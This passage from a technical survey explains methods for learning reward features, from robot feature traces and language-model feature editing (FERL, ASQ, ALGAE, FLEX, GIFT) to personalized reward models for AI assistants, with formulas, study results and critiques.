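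The result is still wrong about height, because this person wants the cup low. Height mattered less than the laptop in this choice, so the person did not mention it, and the learner treated it as irrelevant. Peng and colleagues limit such errors by swapping only the values that appear in the pair. The cup is equally upright in A and B, so swapping uprightness changes nothing. If the learner tried every possible value for an unmentioned feature, it would infer that the person still prefers B when B spills the coffee.

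Peng and colleagues' method also asks for preferences about single features, such as whether the person prefers the size of mushroom A or mushroom B. The training loss is a weighted average of the errors on these answers and on the ordinary comparisons. The method requires a reward that separates into features. They give the counterexample of someone who prefers footballs to basketballs but has no preference about size, colour or bounciness.

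In tests on choosing mushrooms from images and flights from text, the method learned accurate rewards from fewer comparisons than methods that learned only from which option was better. Using both kinds of information worked better than using either alone. In an experiment where people did the mushroom task, the extra questions did not significantly increase the effort of answering.

### Feature traces

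Feature traces let a person add a feature that the robot lacks. Bobu and colleagues ask people to put states in order rather than give each one a number, because ordering is easier, people are unreliable at supplying numbers, and the robot would need very many of them. To teach closeness to the laptop, for example, the person places the robot's hand above the laptop and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable. The method assumes that the feature starts high and never rises along the trace (the *monotonicity assumption*).

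Each pair of states in the trace then becomes a training example, because the earlier state should have a value at least as high as the later one. A trace with n states contains n(n−1)/2 pairs. Bobu and colleagues give the number as n(n+1)/2 because they label the states s₀ to sₙ, which makes n + 1 states. A trace of 31 states, the average length they report in 2022, contains 465 pairs, so ten such traces contain 4,650.

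A neural network φ learns the feature from these pairs. The model for the order of two states is the noisily rational model with the feature in place of the reward:

P(s ≻ s′) = exp φ(s) / (exp φ(s) + exp φ(s′)).

The first part of the training loss is L_ord = −Σ log P(s ≻ s′), summed over all pairs in which s comes before s′. If the network gives the earlier state 0.9 and the later one 0.4, that pair adds 0.47 to the loss. If it swaps the two values, the pair adds 0.97.

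Order within each trace does not determine how traces relate to one another. The network could give the start of one trace a value of 5 and the start of another a value of 1, even if both start above the laptop. The method therefore assumes that all traces start at the same high value and end at the same low one. For every pair of starts and every pair of ends, it adds a second loss:

L_equiv = −Σ [log P(s ≻ s′) + log P(s′ ≻ s)].

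Each term is smallest, at 1.39, when the two values are equal, and rises to 1.63 when they differ by 1. The full loss is L_ord + λL_equiv, where λ sets the relative weight of L_equiv. If no path falls steadily from a feature's highest value to its lowest, the person can state what percentage of the feature's range a trace starts or ends at.

When a push shows that a feature is missing, the robot collects traces, trains the new feature and adds it with a weight of zero. It then uses the original push to update that weight. The 2021 and 2022 papers call this method Feature Expansive Reward Learning, or FERL.

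#### Results with experts

An expert familiar with the method taught six features on a real seven-jointed arm. Bobu and colleagues compared the learned features with the correct formulas at 10,000 states within the arm's reach, many of them far from any trace. Four traces were enough to learn distance to the table and closeness to the laptop. After 10 traces, the network had learned only the general shape of the hardest feature, which penalised being above either of two objects and, less strongly, passing between them.

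The network performed poorly when its input included both positions and orientations, because it relied on accidental correlations between them. The researchers therefore trained it on only one or the other, so someone still had to know which of the two the feature depended on.

They then compared FERL with deep IRL in three tasks where the robot knew one relevant and one irrelevant feature but lacked a second relevant one. Deep IRL also received the known features, and its demonstrations contained about twice as many states as the traces. FERL still learned a reward closer to the true one with any amount of data (p < 0.0001), and it produced better motions (p = 0.0001). FERL improved steadily with more traces, but deep IRL did not improve consistently with more demonstrations, up to the limit of 10. The test suited FERL in one respect, because the true reward was a weighted sum of features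 like the ones the expert taught.

FERL can also start with no features. In tests with one, two or three relevant features, the expert gave up to 10 traces per feature, followed by one to three demonstrations. Deep IRL received up to 10, 20 or 30 demonstrations. Its motions were as good as FERL's when only height above the table mattered, but worse when the reward combined two or three features (p = 0.0097).

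#### Results with novices

Twelve people with technical backgrounds who had not used the method before gave 10 traces for each of three features. Because of the pandemic, they dragged a simulated arm with a mouse, which several complained about. The features learned from their traces were far more accurate than untrained networks (p < 0.0001). They were not significantly worse than those learned from an expert's traces (p = 0.0964), although with so few people a real difference could go undetected.

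When the robot lacked one relevant feature, FERL with a novice's version of that feature learned a better reward than deep IRL did from an expert's demonstrations on the real arm (p < 0.0001). When the robot started with no features and had to combine several taught by novices, FERL had no reliable advantage. Bobu and colleagues attribute this to noise in the features, and point out that deep IRL had better data. The participants might have done better with a real arm, but the study did not test this.

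In the study, the researchers also told participants which features to teach and showed them what each one meant. A user at home who pushes a robot away from a laptop would have to work out what bothered them without that help. Bobu and colleagues add that a person may not know how to demonstrate something as abstract as comfort, and may find it cumbersome to teach a strict limit.

### Moving the object instead of the arm

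A trace can be ambiguous in the same way as a correction. If a cup stands beside the laptop, moving the arm away from one also moves it away from the other. Ngui and colleagues address this by letting the person edit the scene. The robot repeats the same motion while the person moves the laptop away. The arm's path and its distance to the cup stay the same, so only the laptop's position can explain the edit.

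They tested this with a laptop that the robot should avoid and a cup beside it that did not matter. When trained on traces in which the arm moved, every network they tried learned to avoid the area where the two objects had stood. When the laptop moved instead, one network learned a feature close to the correct one. Its inputs describe where the robot's hand is relative to each object, so moving an object left is equivalent to moving the hand right. FERL's original network could not connect the feature with the laptop, and two networks that learned the relations between objects avoided too wide an area.

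In another test, the researchers taught a feature that matters only in some contexts, namely avoiding the laptop while carrying an open cup. They added "no preference" traces with a closed cup, along which the feature should stay constant. The two networks that had avoided too wide an area were best at learning to ignore the laptop when the cup was closed. But all the new networks relied on labels the researchers had supplied, such as whether an object was open, fragile or hot. They would still be unable to learn a preference that depends on an unlabelled property. The researchers also made all the traces themselves, so it is unclear whether users would think to move the laptop instead of the arm.

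### Judgements of similarity

SIRL, which Bobu and other colleagues published in 2023, questions people less directly, by asking them to judge which motions are similar. A network then learns a representation in which motions that people consider similar have similar values. Two motions that pass the laptop at the same distance should count as similar even if the position of the arm's elbow differs, so the network can learn to ignore the elbow. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues describe this as learning an encoding implicitly, in contrast to teaching features explicitly.

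People who cannot say what makes a motion comfortable may still be able to say which motions feel alike. A robot can learn features from these judgments, but the features have no names, so the robot cannot ask about a particular one, and people cannot easily check what it measures.

### Teaching when a feature matters

The importance of a feature can depend on context, as with the full and empty mugs near a laptop. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues argue that context changes how relevant a feature is but not the preference behind it. Someone who values safety over efficiency does so whether a stove is hot or off, but the robot needs to keep its distance only when the stove is hot. A robot that learned a separate reward for each temperature would have to relearn that preference for each one.

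Their method adds a *calibrated feature* on top of each original one, a function φ′(φ(s), s) that takes the original feature's value and the whole state and returns an adjusted value between 0 and 1. It should return the same value at every distance from the stove when the stove is off, but distinguish sharply between near and far when it is hot. The reward is a weighted sum of calibrated features, so its weights can stay the same when somebody turns on the stove.

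To teach a calibrated feature, the person compares two states and chooses the one in which the robot better respects a named feature, such as distance to the laptop. For this feature, an empty mug beside the laptop is better than a full one. The person can also answer that the two states are equal, which teaches the network that distance to the stove is irrelevant when the stove is off. Ordinary comparisons then determine the features' weights.

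#### The tenfold saving

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues tested the method with simulated users in three robot-arm tasks, each with three features. They compared it with networks that learned a shared representation from up to 50 different preferences. Their method needed a tenth as many ordinary comparisons to learn a new preference as accurately as those networks. With only 5 to 10 comparisons, it was up to 15 per cent more accurate.

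The tenfold saving does not include the questions each method used beforehand to learn its representation, which numbered 100 when one feature depended on context and 300 when all three did. In the first case, a user who then answers 10 ordinary comparisons instead of 100 answers 110 questions in total instead of 200, a saving of less than half. The saving approaches tenfold only if the robot reuses the calibrated features for many tasks.

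When only one feature depended on context, the method also had the advantage of starting with that feature identified, so all its early questions could be about it. Its lead narrowed when all three features depended on context. The simulated users' true rewards were weighted sums of calibrated features, which is the form the method assumes. Even so, some learned features varied with distance when the stove was off or the cup was empty, because the randomly chosen questions included too few of those cases.

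#### The study with people

Twelve people taught a simulated robot how a utensil's sharpness should affect its distance from a person, and how a stove's heat should affect the robot's distance from the stove. They answered 100 questions about each. They then rated four unlabelled models. One used the original feature, and the other three used calibrated versions trained on their first 25, first 50 or all 100 answers.

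Participants rated every calibrated version above the original (p < 0.05). They also rated versions calibrated with 50 answers above those calibrated with 25 (p < 0.05), but ratings levelled off between 50 and 100 answers. The study measured whether people thought the model had captured their preference, not whether a robot behaved better with it.

Participants disagreed about what they wanted. For distance to the person, six shared roughly the same preference and the other six had five variations on it. For the stove, seven agreed and the other five each wanted something different. A default taught by a crowd would therefore have suited only about half of these users.

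### Indifference and inattention

A robot can also have the correct feature and still learn the wrong weight for it because the demonstrations contain too little information about that feature. Somebody who concentrates on keeping a cup level may let its distance from the laptop vary, even though they care about the laptop. Such a feature is *underspecified*, because demonstrations by somebody who doesn't care about the laptop would look the same.

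Merker and colleagues express the problem by giving each feature its own rationality coefficient:

P(τ) ∝ exp(β₁w₁Φ₁(τ) + β₂w₂Φ₂(τ) + … + β_k w_kΦ_k(τ)).

Here βᵢ measures how much the person attended to feature i. Suppose one person gives the laptop a weight of 4 but ignores it, so its β is 0. Another attends to it fully but gives it a weight of 0. The product βw is 0 for both, so the model predicts the same demonstrations from them. We cannot tell the two people apart by collecting more demonstrations of the same kind, and ordinary IRL gives the laptop a weight near zero in both cases.

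Their method, Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying (ASQ), looks for features that vary widely across a person's demonstrations. For example, if the laptop totals in five demonstrations are 1.2, 1.9, 0.8, 2.4 and 1.7, their variance is 0.385. Whether this is large depends on the feature's scale and on the task, so the program simulates demonstrators who do and do not optimise each feature, and records how much the feature varies in each case. It then calculates which set of underspecified features would best explain the observed variances.

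Each added feature doubles the number of possible feature sets, from 16 with four features to 256 with eight. A language model shortens the list by removing features that a typical person would consider irrelevant. This also saves the user from pointless questions, but a user with unusual priorities may never be asked about a feature that matters to them.

The robot then names the flagged feature, for example by saying it is uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations that focus on that feature. When it fits the weights, it assumes a high β for the flagged feature in the new demonstrations and a low β in the old ones, and the reverse for the other features. If the distance still varies at random in the new demonstrations, the person probably does not care about it.

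In simulation, each user gave 10 demonstrations that neglected one or two features, then up to five new demonstrations. ASQ generally recovered more reward than asking about random features. Neglecting height above the table did little harm, because motions that did well on the other three features also tended to stay low.

#### The study with a real arm

Merker and colleagues had 12 people teach a real robot arm to carry a mug. Each person gave demonstrations under three conditions: after a request with no guidance, after watching the robot perform the task as it had learned it so far, and after hearing which feature the robot was uncertain about. The table shows the average change in reward, on a scale where 1 is the difference between the best and worst test motions.

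| What the robot did before asking | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Gave no guidance | −0.018 |
| Showed its current motion | −0.016 |
| Named the uncertain feature | +0.021 |

Naming the feature was significantly better than either alternative (p < 0.001), but the gain was only about 2 per cent of the scale and depended on how the program used the demonstrations. The program assumed that people were attending to a particular feature only in the condition where the robot named it. Without that assumption, the same demonstrations changed the reward by −0.017, about the same as in the other conditions. When the program made the assumption in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. The gain may therefore have come more from the assumption than from any improvement in the demonstrations.

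The question changed people's demonstrations. Most reported emphasising the named feature, and they controlled the other features less tightly. People who had watched the robot's motion often misidentified the problem. But "distance to the laptop" was ambiguous. Some participants demonstrated a safe working distance, while others moved as far away as they could, so the named feature varied more between people than in the other conditions. A robot that pooled their demonstrations could wrongly infer that people were not paying attention to the feature.

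Participants did not find the named-feature condition significantly less demanding. Five preferred it, five preferred watching the robot, and two preferred no guidance. The researchers had told everyone to care about all four features, and the robot always named the correct one. The study therefore tested whether a question can direct people's attention, but not whether the robot can recognise when someone doesn't care about a feature.

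ASQ also cannot flag a feature outside its candidate set, because the robot cannot measure that feature's variance or ask about it by name.

### Comparisons aimed at one feature

In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues have the robot ask the person to compare two motions instead of giving more demonstrations, since the person has already found the feature hard to demonstrate. The robot first keeps what it learned about the weights of well-demonstrated features, discards what it learned about the weights of underspecified ones, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. It then chooses the pair of motions whose comparison it expects to be most informative. Since most of its uncertainty is about the underspecified features, the two motions tend to differ in those.

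Across 20 simulated settings, the adjusted belief produced an average of 13.0 per cent more reward than ordinary preference learning after five questions. The largest gain was 30.8 per cent, after four questions in one setting. Choosing questions about the underspecified features without adjusting the belief would leave the misleading weights from the demonstrations in place at the start.

The robot can also tell the person which feature to focus on when comparing the motions. In a study with 12 people, the adjusted belief and the explanation each improved the learned reward after 10 questions (both p < 0.001), and the benefit was larger when the robot used both (p = 0.002). Explanations also made the questions easier to answer. As in the earlier study, the researchers supplied the correct list of underspecified features, so they did not test the effect of a wrong diagnosis.

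These participants reported much less physical effort than those in the ASQ study (3.8 versus 31.7 on a standard workload scale). Their overall workload was not significantly lower, and the comparison was between two separate groups.

The drawback of focusing on one feature is that an answer about the laptop alone gives no evidence about how to trade it off against keeping the cup level. When one feature was underspecified in simulation, explanations helped for the first few questions, but then performance declined. The method limits the total size of the weights, so as the weight on the laptop feature grew, the others shrank. One participant was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the rest, and another preferred to balance them all. Merker and colleagues suggest that the robot should ask people to consider more features as it resolves the first ones, but they have not tested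 when to do this or whether the changing instructions would confuse people.

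## Features proposed and edited by language models

The instruction "Don't spill coffee on my laptop" identifies the object that matters and why. A demonstration of the same preference is only a path, which a learner can explain in several ways. But the instruction doesn't specify how far the robot should detour to avoid the laptop. Several recent methods therefore use language to choose the features and demonstrations to fit their weights. A language model turns the person's words into features the robot can compute, and uses what it has learned from text to judge which things usually matter.

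### Selecting and adding features

In *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions*, Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) used a language model to remove irrelevant objects from a robot's camera image. Their program lists the objects in the image, such as water, an orange and a drill, and the model selects those that matter for the instruction. For "bring me the fruit", it keeps the orange, and the robot learns from an image with everything else blanked out. The robot learns by imitating demonstrations and does not learn a reward. The model's selections were similar to those people made by hand and took a fraction of the time.

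This method can itself leave out a feature that matters. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the instruction "throw away the can". Because the instruction does not mention electronics, the language model blanks out a laptop on the floor, and no demonstration can then teach the robot to avoid it. The paper's method, PLGA, looks for pairs of demonstrations whose differences the instruction does not explain, and asks the model what hidden preference could explain them. In one test, a person steered a four-legged robot straight ahead when a shirt lay on the floor, but around a drill. The robot then also avoided a laptop, which had not appeared in any demonstration. In nine simulated tests with widely shared preferences, such as keeping away from hot objects, PLGA tended to do better than the original method, but only four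 of the differences were significant.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, applied a similar comparison to rewards. Their method, ALGAE, repeats four steps:

1. Compute the robot's best motion under its current reward.
2. Give a language model this motion and the person's demonstration, and ask for one feature that explains the difference.
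3. Have the model write code for the feature, and add it to the set.
4. Refit the weights with IRL and check whether the robot's new motion matches the demonstration. If not, start again.

Without a laptop feature, the coffee robot passes over the laptop, while the demonstration goes around it. The language model can use this difference to propose distance to the laptop as a feature. The table shows how well a simulated arm performed after the researchers removed one feature, let each method learn, and then moved the objects. A score of 1 is the best possible motion and 0 is the worst.

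| Method | Laptop | Height above table | Uprightness | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALGAE | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Model lists all features at once | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Model also sets the weights | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Reward learned from raw state | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Random motion | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.38 |

ALGAE had a large lead for the laptop but almost none for distance to the person. Without a robot motion to compare with the demonstration, the language model tended to propose many irrelevant features. This was worse in a cluttered real room, where the model proposed the robot's position relative to every object.

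The simulated test was easier than a home would be. The scene description listed only a person, a laptop and the tabletop, and the prompt described the cup as fragile and at risk of slipping, which hints at keeping it low. ALGAE also used the true features, which a real robot would not have, to compare the two motions and determine when to stop. Peng and colleagues suggest that a person could judge the motion instead, but they did not test this.

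### Filtering measurements and matching new objects

A language model can also help when the robot learns from raw measurements instead of named features. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, describe an arm with 19 measurements of positions and rotations. The language model marks which of these matter for an instruction, and the reward network pays a penalty if its output depends on the others:

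L_mask = Σ |r(s⁽ʲ⁾) − r(s)|, summed over states s and irrelevant measurements j,

where s⁽ʲ⁾ is the state s with random noise added to measurement j. If the model wrongly marks the laptop's position as irrelevant, the network can still use it when the demonstrations give strong enough evidence. Setting the supposedly irrelevant measurements to zero would rule this out, and that alternative performed poorly with the language model's imperfect selections. A network that received the instruction without any marking needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to match Masked IRL.

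Instructions can also be too vague to identify a feature. Given "stay away", the language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path and proposes a fuller instruction, such as "stay away from the table". In tests with six simple preferences, its proposals included the right one 76 per cent of the time. Clarifying the instructions raised the share of marked measurements that were relevant from 53 to 71 per cent, compared with 79 per cent for instructions that were clear from the start. The model missed about a tenth of the relevant measurements with or without clarification, but none when the instructions were clear from the start.

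*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) addresses objects that were absent from training. Suppose somebody shows a robot how to pack a paintbrush. A language model compares the demonstration with a motion the person did not choose, and infers the intention "pack art supplies". When the robot later encounters modelling clay, the model matches it to the paintbrush by role, so the robot applies its existing paintbrush reward to the clay. Matching by appearance would instead have paired the paintbrush with a scrubbing brush, and matching by name would have paired it with a toothbrush.

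Across four tasks with more than 50 new objects, GIFT was better than the alternatives at predicting which of two motions a simulated person would prefer, by 7 per cent on the two simpler tasks and 20 per cent on the two harder ones. But Amin and colleagues acknowledge that the language model varies unpredictably in how general an intention it infers, and that GIFT does not abstain when the model is uncertain. GIFT can therefore produce features that are too general or too specific, as an engineer can.

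### Adding, generalising and masking

ALGAE only adds features, and GIFT only extends existing ones. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* combines three kinds of edit in a method called FLEX. The person watches the robot move and comments on its motion, and a language model edits the feature set in a fixed order. Suppose the coffee robot's only feature is distance to a bowl, and the person says, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!"

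- **ADD.** The model checks whether the existing features cover the comment. They do not, so it proposes distance to the laptop and writes code to compute it.
- **GENERALIZE.** The model infers the intention behind the comment, which is to protect electronics from liquid. It then replaces the laptop feature with distance to electronic devices.
- **MASK.** The model considers each feature separately and removes any that the task does not need, here the distance to the bowl.

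The order matters because each step works on the previous step's result. If GENERALIZE came first, there would be no laptop feature to widen, and the program would need a second pass. After the edits, the robot fits the weights to demonstrations, as in ordinary IRL. It ignores what the comment implies about the weights, so if the laptop feature already exists, the comment "stay even further away from the laptop" does not raise its weight.

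In the GENERALIZE step, a language model can contribute knowledge that the demonstrations lack. In the researchers' scene, the laptop and the phone are both labeled "metal" and "electronic", and the bowl has neither label. Demonstrations in this scene cannot show which of the two properties matters, but a language model can choose "electronic" because its training covers the damage coffee does to laptops. However, it can choose only from labels that the researchers supplied. They also gave it sample code for a distance feature that counts only how far the arm intrudes into a fixed radius, so it did not have to work out a suitable formula.

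#### Seven kinds of faulty feature set

The researchers first tested FLEX on small grid worlds. In one, the robot should avoid hot appliances, and the person says, "Don't burn yourself on the stove." In the simplest scenario, the feature set lacks a stove feature. In the hardest, it also contains an irrelevant fridge feature, and the new stove feature must be widened to cover a kettle. The researchers compared FLEX with ALGAE, with a method that lists every feature it can generate and then only masks them, and with a single request to the language model for a new feature set. The scores again run from 0 to 1.

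| Edits needed | FLEX | ALGAE (only adds) | Only masks | Single request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Generalise | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Mask | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Add and generalise | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Add and mask | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| Generalise and mask | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| All three | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

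Methods limited to one kind of edit did well when the scenario needed only that edit, but scored as low as 0.43 otherwise. This is partly because the researchers built the scenarios from FLEX's own three operations. The comparison with the single request is more informative, since that method could make any edit. It was erratic, scoring 0.99 in one of the scenarios with two faults but only 0.64 when it just had to add a feature. All the methods used GPT-4o, an older language model, so it is unclear whether a current model would still benefit from separate steps.

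The researchers also ran each operation alone 105 times. ADD made the wrong edit in 8.6 per cent of trials, GENERALIZE in 5.7 per cent and MASK in 3.8 per cent. If these errors were independent, about 17 per cent of comments would lead to at least one wrong edit. FLEX's high scores suggest that many errors did little harm or that a later step repaired them.

#### Five comments in a row

A second test used a simulated arm and a series of comments, with each method building on its own earlier edits. This is the sequence for the coffee robot:

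| Stage | Objects on the table | Comment | Edit needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bowl | "Go near the bowl" | Add the bowl |
| 2 | Bowl and laptop | "Don't spill on my laptop" | Add the laptop |
| 3 | Bowl overlapping the laptop | "Wait, ignore the bowl now" | Mask the bowl |
| 4 | Phone overlapping the laptop | "Good, don't spill on my laptop" | None |
| 5 | Phone | "Don't spill on my phone too" | Widen the laptop to electronics |

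In stage 4, the robot avoids the phone only because it lies beside the laptop. The person has no reason to complain until the laptop is gone. A comment can therefore reveal a missing feature only after its absence has affected the robot's behaviour.

Across this sequence and two similar ones, with a lit candle and a bowling ball, FLEX learned the reward after one or two comments and kept doing well, so it must often have widened the laptop feature before the phone made this necessary. The other methods needed more comments, and their performance declined as they added spurious features and fitted their features too closely to the latest scene.

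#### The study with people

Twelve people, five of them new to robots, then tried FLEX, ALGAE and the masking method. They watched a simulated arm's current motion beside a goal motion and typed five comments for each method. They rated FLEX above ALGAE for performing the task (p = 0.035), understanding what they wanted (p = 0.006) and changing only what they asked it to change (p = 0.047). They also rated it above the masking method for understanding (p = 0.031). FLEX had no significant advantage in ease of use.

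The researchers later combined the participants' comments with experts' demonstrations on a real arm, and FLEX learned the intended reward by the end of each sequence. People's own wording was therefore good enough for the language model. But the researchers had assigned each task a preference, such as keeping coffee away from electronics, and used the goal motion to show it to participants, so the comments did not express the participants' own preferences.

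### Rewards written entirely by a language model

Some systems have a language model write the whole reward function as code. In Eureka (Ma and colleagues, 2023), the model writes several candidates, a robot trains on each, and the model revises the best one using numerical results. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) found that a missing feature can go unnoticed in these results. They asked for a reward that would make a simulated humanoid push a package gently to a target, but the humanoid trained on Eureka's reward threw the package. Because the package still reached the target, the results didn't show the model that it needed to add a feature for gentleness.

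Their own system, RDA, also has a model watch videos of the trained robot. In one round, the robot was pushing the package with its torso. The original code rewarded the average contact of the two hands, so one hand fully on the package would earn half the contact reward. RDA changed the structure of the reward, not only its coefficients. It added a term for the smaller of the two contacts, which is zero unless both hands touch the package, and multiplied the reward for forward movement by that term, so the robot could earn nothing for pushing with its torso.

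Over five rounds, the score for following the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68 on this task, compared with 0.28 for Eureka and 0.08 for the benchmark's hand-written reward. Across four whole-body tasks, the averages were 0.70, 0.47 and 0.25, respectively. On two representative tasks, most of the improvement over Eureka came from adding the video analysis. However, another language model scored the videos, and it could have missed faults that are hard to see, such as excessive force.

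The example also shows a model adding a requirement that was not in the instruction. The robot was supposed to stand behind the package, maintain contact and push, but the model added "both hands" when it divided the instruction into steps. Most people would probably approve, but it is a needless restriction for somebody who only wanted the package moved.

### Users with unusual preferences

The main objection to all these methods is that a language model supplies common preferences, so it may fail when a user's preferences are unusual. The FLEX paper concedes that the method's reliance on common sense "breaks down for personal or counterintuitive" preferences. Peng and colleagues state that ALGAE works only when the model's expectations match the behaviour the person wants. Such users may not be rare, since five of the 12 people in Forsey-Smerek and colleagues' study did not share the majority's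 preference about the stove.

The risk differs between FLEX's three operations. Suppose the wooden bowl on the table is an heirloom, and its owner cares more about it than about an old laptop. If the owner mentions the bowl, ADD can create the feature from those words. GENERALIZE relies on a guess about why the bowl matters, and may widen the feature to all dishware, including the saucer where the cup should land. After a later comment about something else, MASK may delete the bowl feature because bowls do not usually matter. The model also receives the earlier comments, which reduces this risk but does not remove it.

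FLEX's experiments cannot measure the problem, because all the assigned preferences were conventional. In the five-stage sequence, the researchers even treat "go near the bowl" as the person's mistake, so a robot that ignored this odd request would have scored well.

Other experiments give some evidence that language models can handle unusual preferences if people state them. Hwang and colleagues drew from 242 simulated preferences, which cover every combination of seeking, avoiding or ignoring five features, except ignoring all five. Some were strange, such as wanting the coffee close to the laptop. Strange preferences were less of a problem for Masked IRL because the language model only had to identify the laptop as relevant, and the demonstrations showed whether to approach or avoid it. But the researchers chose the five features, so no simulated user cared about a feature they had not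 anticipated.

The most direct evidence comes from PLGA, in which the language model lists a user's possible preferences with a probability for each. The program calculates the entropy of these probabilities, H = −Σ p log p, which is higher when they are more evenly spread, and can query the user when it is 1 or more. With natural logarithms, four equally likely preferences have an entropy of 1.39, while probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 give 0.39. Entropy was significantly higher for personal matters, such as a favourite food, than for widely shared preferences (p = 0.005).

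Twelve people then described their own preferences about food, dishes and objects to avoid. Robots that used these answers succeeded more often than robots that relied on the language model's guesses. Of the alternatives, the version that did not consider preferences did best, so guessing a preference seems to have been no better than leaving it out.

This safeguard works when the model can tell that people differ. It probably can for favourite foods, but it may be confident that nobody wants coffee near a laptop, and then it will not ask a user who does. The language-model filter in ASQ has the same weakness, because it removes questions that a typical person would find irrelevant. ALGAE's comparison of motions is a second check that does not depend on the model's confidence. If the robot's motion still differs from the demonstration after the model has added a feature, that feature was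 probably wrong or incomplete. But the next guess comes from the same model, so after a few failures it would make more sense to ask the person.

People could also inspect the feature list and correct it themselves. In the PLGA study, participants found this more frustrating and effortful than describing their preference in a sentence (both p < 0.001). An unusual user can therefore correct the model more easily with a sentence, if they know what is bothering them. Somebody who can't put it into words would need another way to teach the feature, such as a feature trace.

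## Reward features for users of AI assistants

An AI assistant's responses also have features, such as how helpful, factual or concise they are. Suppose somebody asks for stretches for a sore back, and the assistant drafts two responses with the same content, one as a bulleted list and one as a paragraph. A reward based only on helpfulness, factuality and concision gives both drafts the same score, so it cannot reflect the preference of a user who dislikes lists.

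In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a *reward model* learns to predict their choices, usually with the noisily rational model. Developers then train the assistant to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

The usual reward model is a large network that outputs a single number, so nobody has to name any features. But it learns from all users' choices together and scores a response the same way for every user. Researchers have tried to personalize the reward by splitting it into features and weighting them differently for each user.

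### Features named by hand

Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) built a reward from 14 features in *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*. For 13 of them, they wrote a question about an attribute, such as helpfulness, factuality, readability or bias, and had a language model score every response on it. The last feature was the response's length. They then used logistic regression to fit one weight per feature to people's choices. The reward is a weighted sum, like the coffee robot's, but its features come mostly from a language model's scores instead of formulas that measure distance.

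A model with 14 weights can fit little of the noise in its training data. To test this, the researchers trained two copies of each kind of reward model on separate sets of 10,000 comparisons. They used one copy to pick the best of up to 256 responses, then checked whether the other copy scored that response as highly. The compositional copies agreed much more closely than the ordinary ones, and about 500 comparisons were enough to make the compositional copies consistent.

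The researchers also used each reward model to pick the best of 16 responses. Another language model, Claude 2, judged the picks against random responses in place of people. When both methods used the same underlying language model, the compositional model's picks beat a random response 74 per cent of the time on one dataset, compared with 59 per cent for the ordinary model's. On another dataset the figures were 58 and 56 per cent, a difference within the margin of error.

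This method gives all users the same weights and uses only features the researchers thought of. None of the 14 features directly measures formatting, for example. Go and colleagues suggested that a language model could discover the features as well as score them.

### Features discovered from a questionnaire

*FaST* (Thonet, Kruszewski et al., 2025) followed up this suggestion and also fitted separate weights for each user. Every user answers the same questionnaire of at most about 100 questions, picking one of several responses to each. Before anybody answers, the language model GPT-4o reads the whole questionnaire and lists 20 features on which the responses differ, such as playfulness. A smaller model then scores each response from 1 to 5 on each feature. The recorded score is an average weighted by the model's probabilities, so a probability of 0.4 for a score of 3 and 0.6 for a score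 of 4 gives 3.6. This leaves only 20 weights to learn for each user, one per feature.

The researchers tested this on two datasets. In the first, ten fantasy characters choose between three actions. In the second, eight users with different tastes in tone, detail and difficulty choose between four explanations. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted choices outside its training data, which included 64 choices per character or 50 per user.

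| Method | Characters | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| FaST's reward model | 69.4% | 75.3% |
| Compositional model with the same 20 features | 66.5% | 72.8% |
| Ordinary reward model, one per user | 63.9% | 72.0% |
| Language model shown the user's choices | 45.5% | 30.0% |
| Random guess | 33.3% | 25.0% |

The ordinary reward model predicted at least 96 per cent of its training choices, so it had mostly memorised them. The compositional model used the features GPT-4o had discovered, so its lower score comes from how it rated responses and fitted weights. The comparison does not show whether discovered features are better than features named by hand.

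One character, a barbarian called Grog, prefers blunt and aggressive actions, which GPT-4o rarely wrote. A language-model judge rated how well the best available actions suited Grog, and the average was 2.87 out of 5. A model trained on Grog's learned weights produced new actions that scored 3.30. Weights on general features can therefore guide a model to responses that were not among the options, which could help users with unusual preferences.

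However, GPT-4o wrote the responses, made the users' choices and named the features, so the features were likely to fit the choices well. Real users may care about something that GPT-4o didn't vary in the responses or name as a feature. For example, if every response in the questionnaire were a paragraph, the responses would give GPT-4o no basis for proposing a feature for bulleted lists.

### Features learned from many people's choices

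The features can also come from the choices themselves, pooled across many people as Katz and colleagues proposed for drivers. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, do this for language models. Their *reward-feature model* gives user h the reward

r_h(x, y) = w_h · φ(x, y),

where x is the prompt, y is the response, φ is a list of features shared by all users, and w_h is that user's own list of weights. The features come from a language model whose final layer has one output for each feature.

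One reason to give each user separate weights is that users can disagree about which response is better. If 51 per cent prefer one response to a question and 49 per cent prefer the other, an assistant that always gives the majority's choice disappoints 49 per cent of users every time. An assistant that gives each response in proportion to how many users prefer it disappoints everybody about half the time. An assistant that knows who is asking could satisfy all of them.

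#### Training and adaptation

Training adjusts the features and all the raters' weights together. The data are ordinary comparisons, each labeled with the rater who made it. The loss is the same cross-entropy as in Katz and colleagues' driving study, but each comparison uses that rater's weights.

Because the raters share the features, the network has to learn qualities that explain many people's choices. The designer has to limit the number of features, because with too many, the model could in effect become a separate reward model for each rater.

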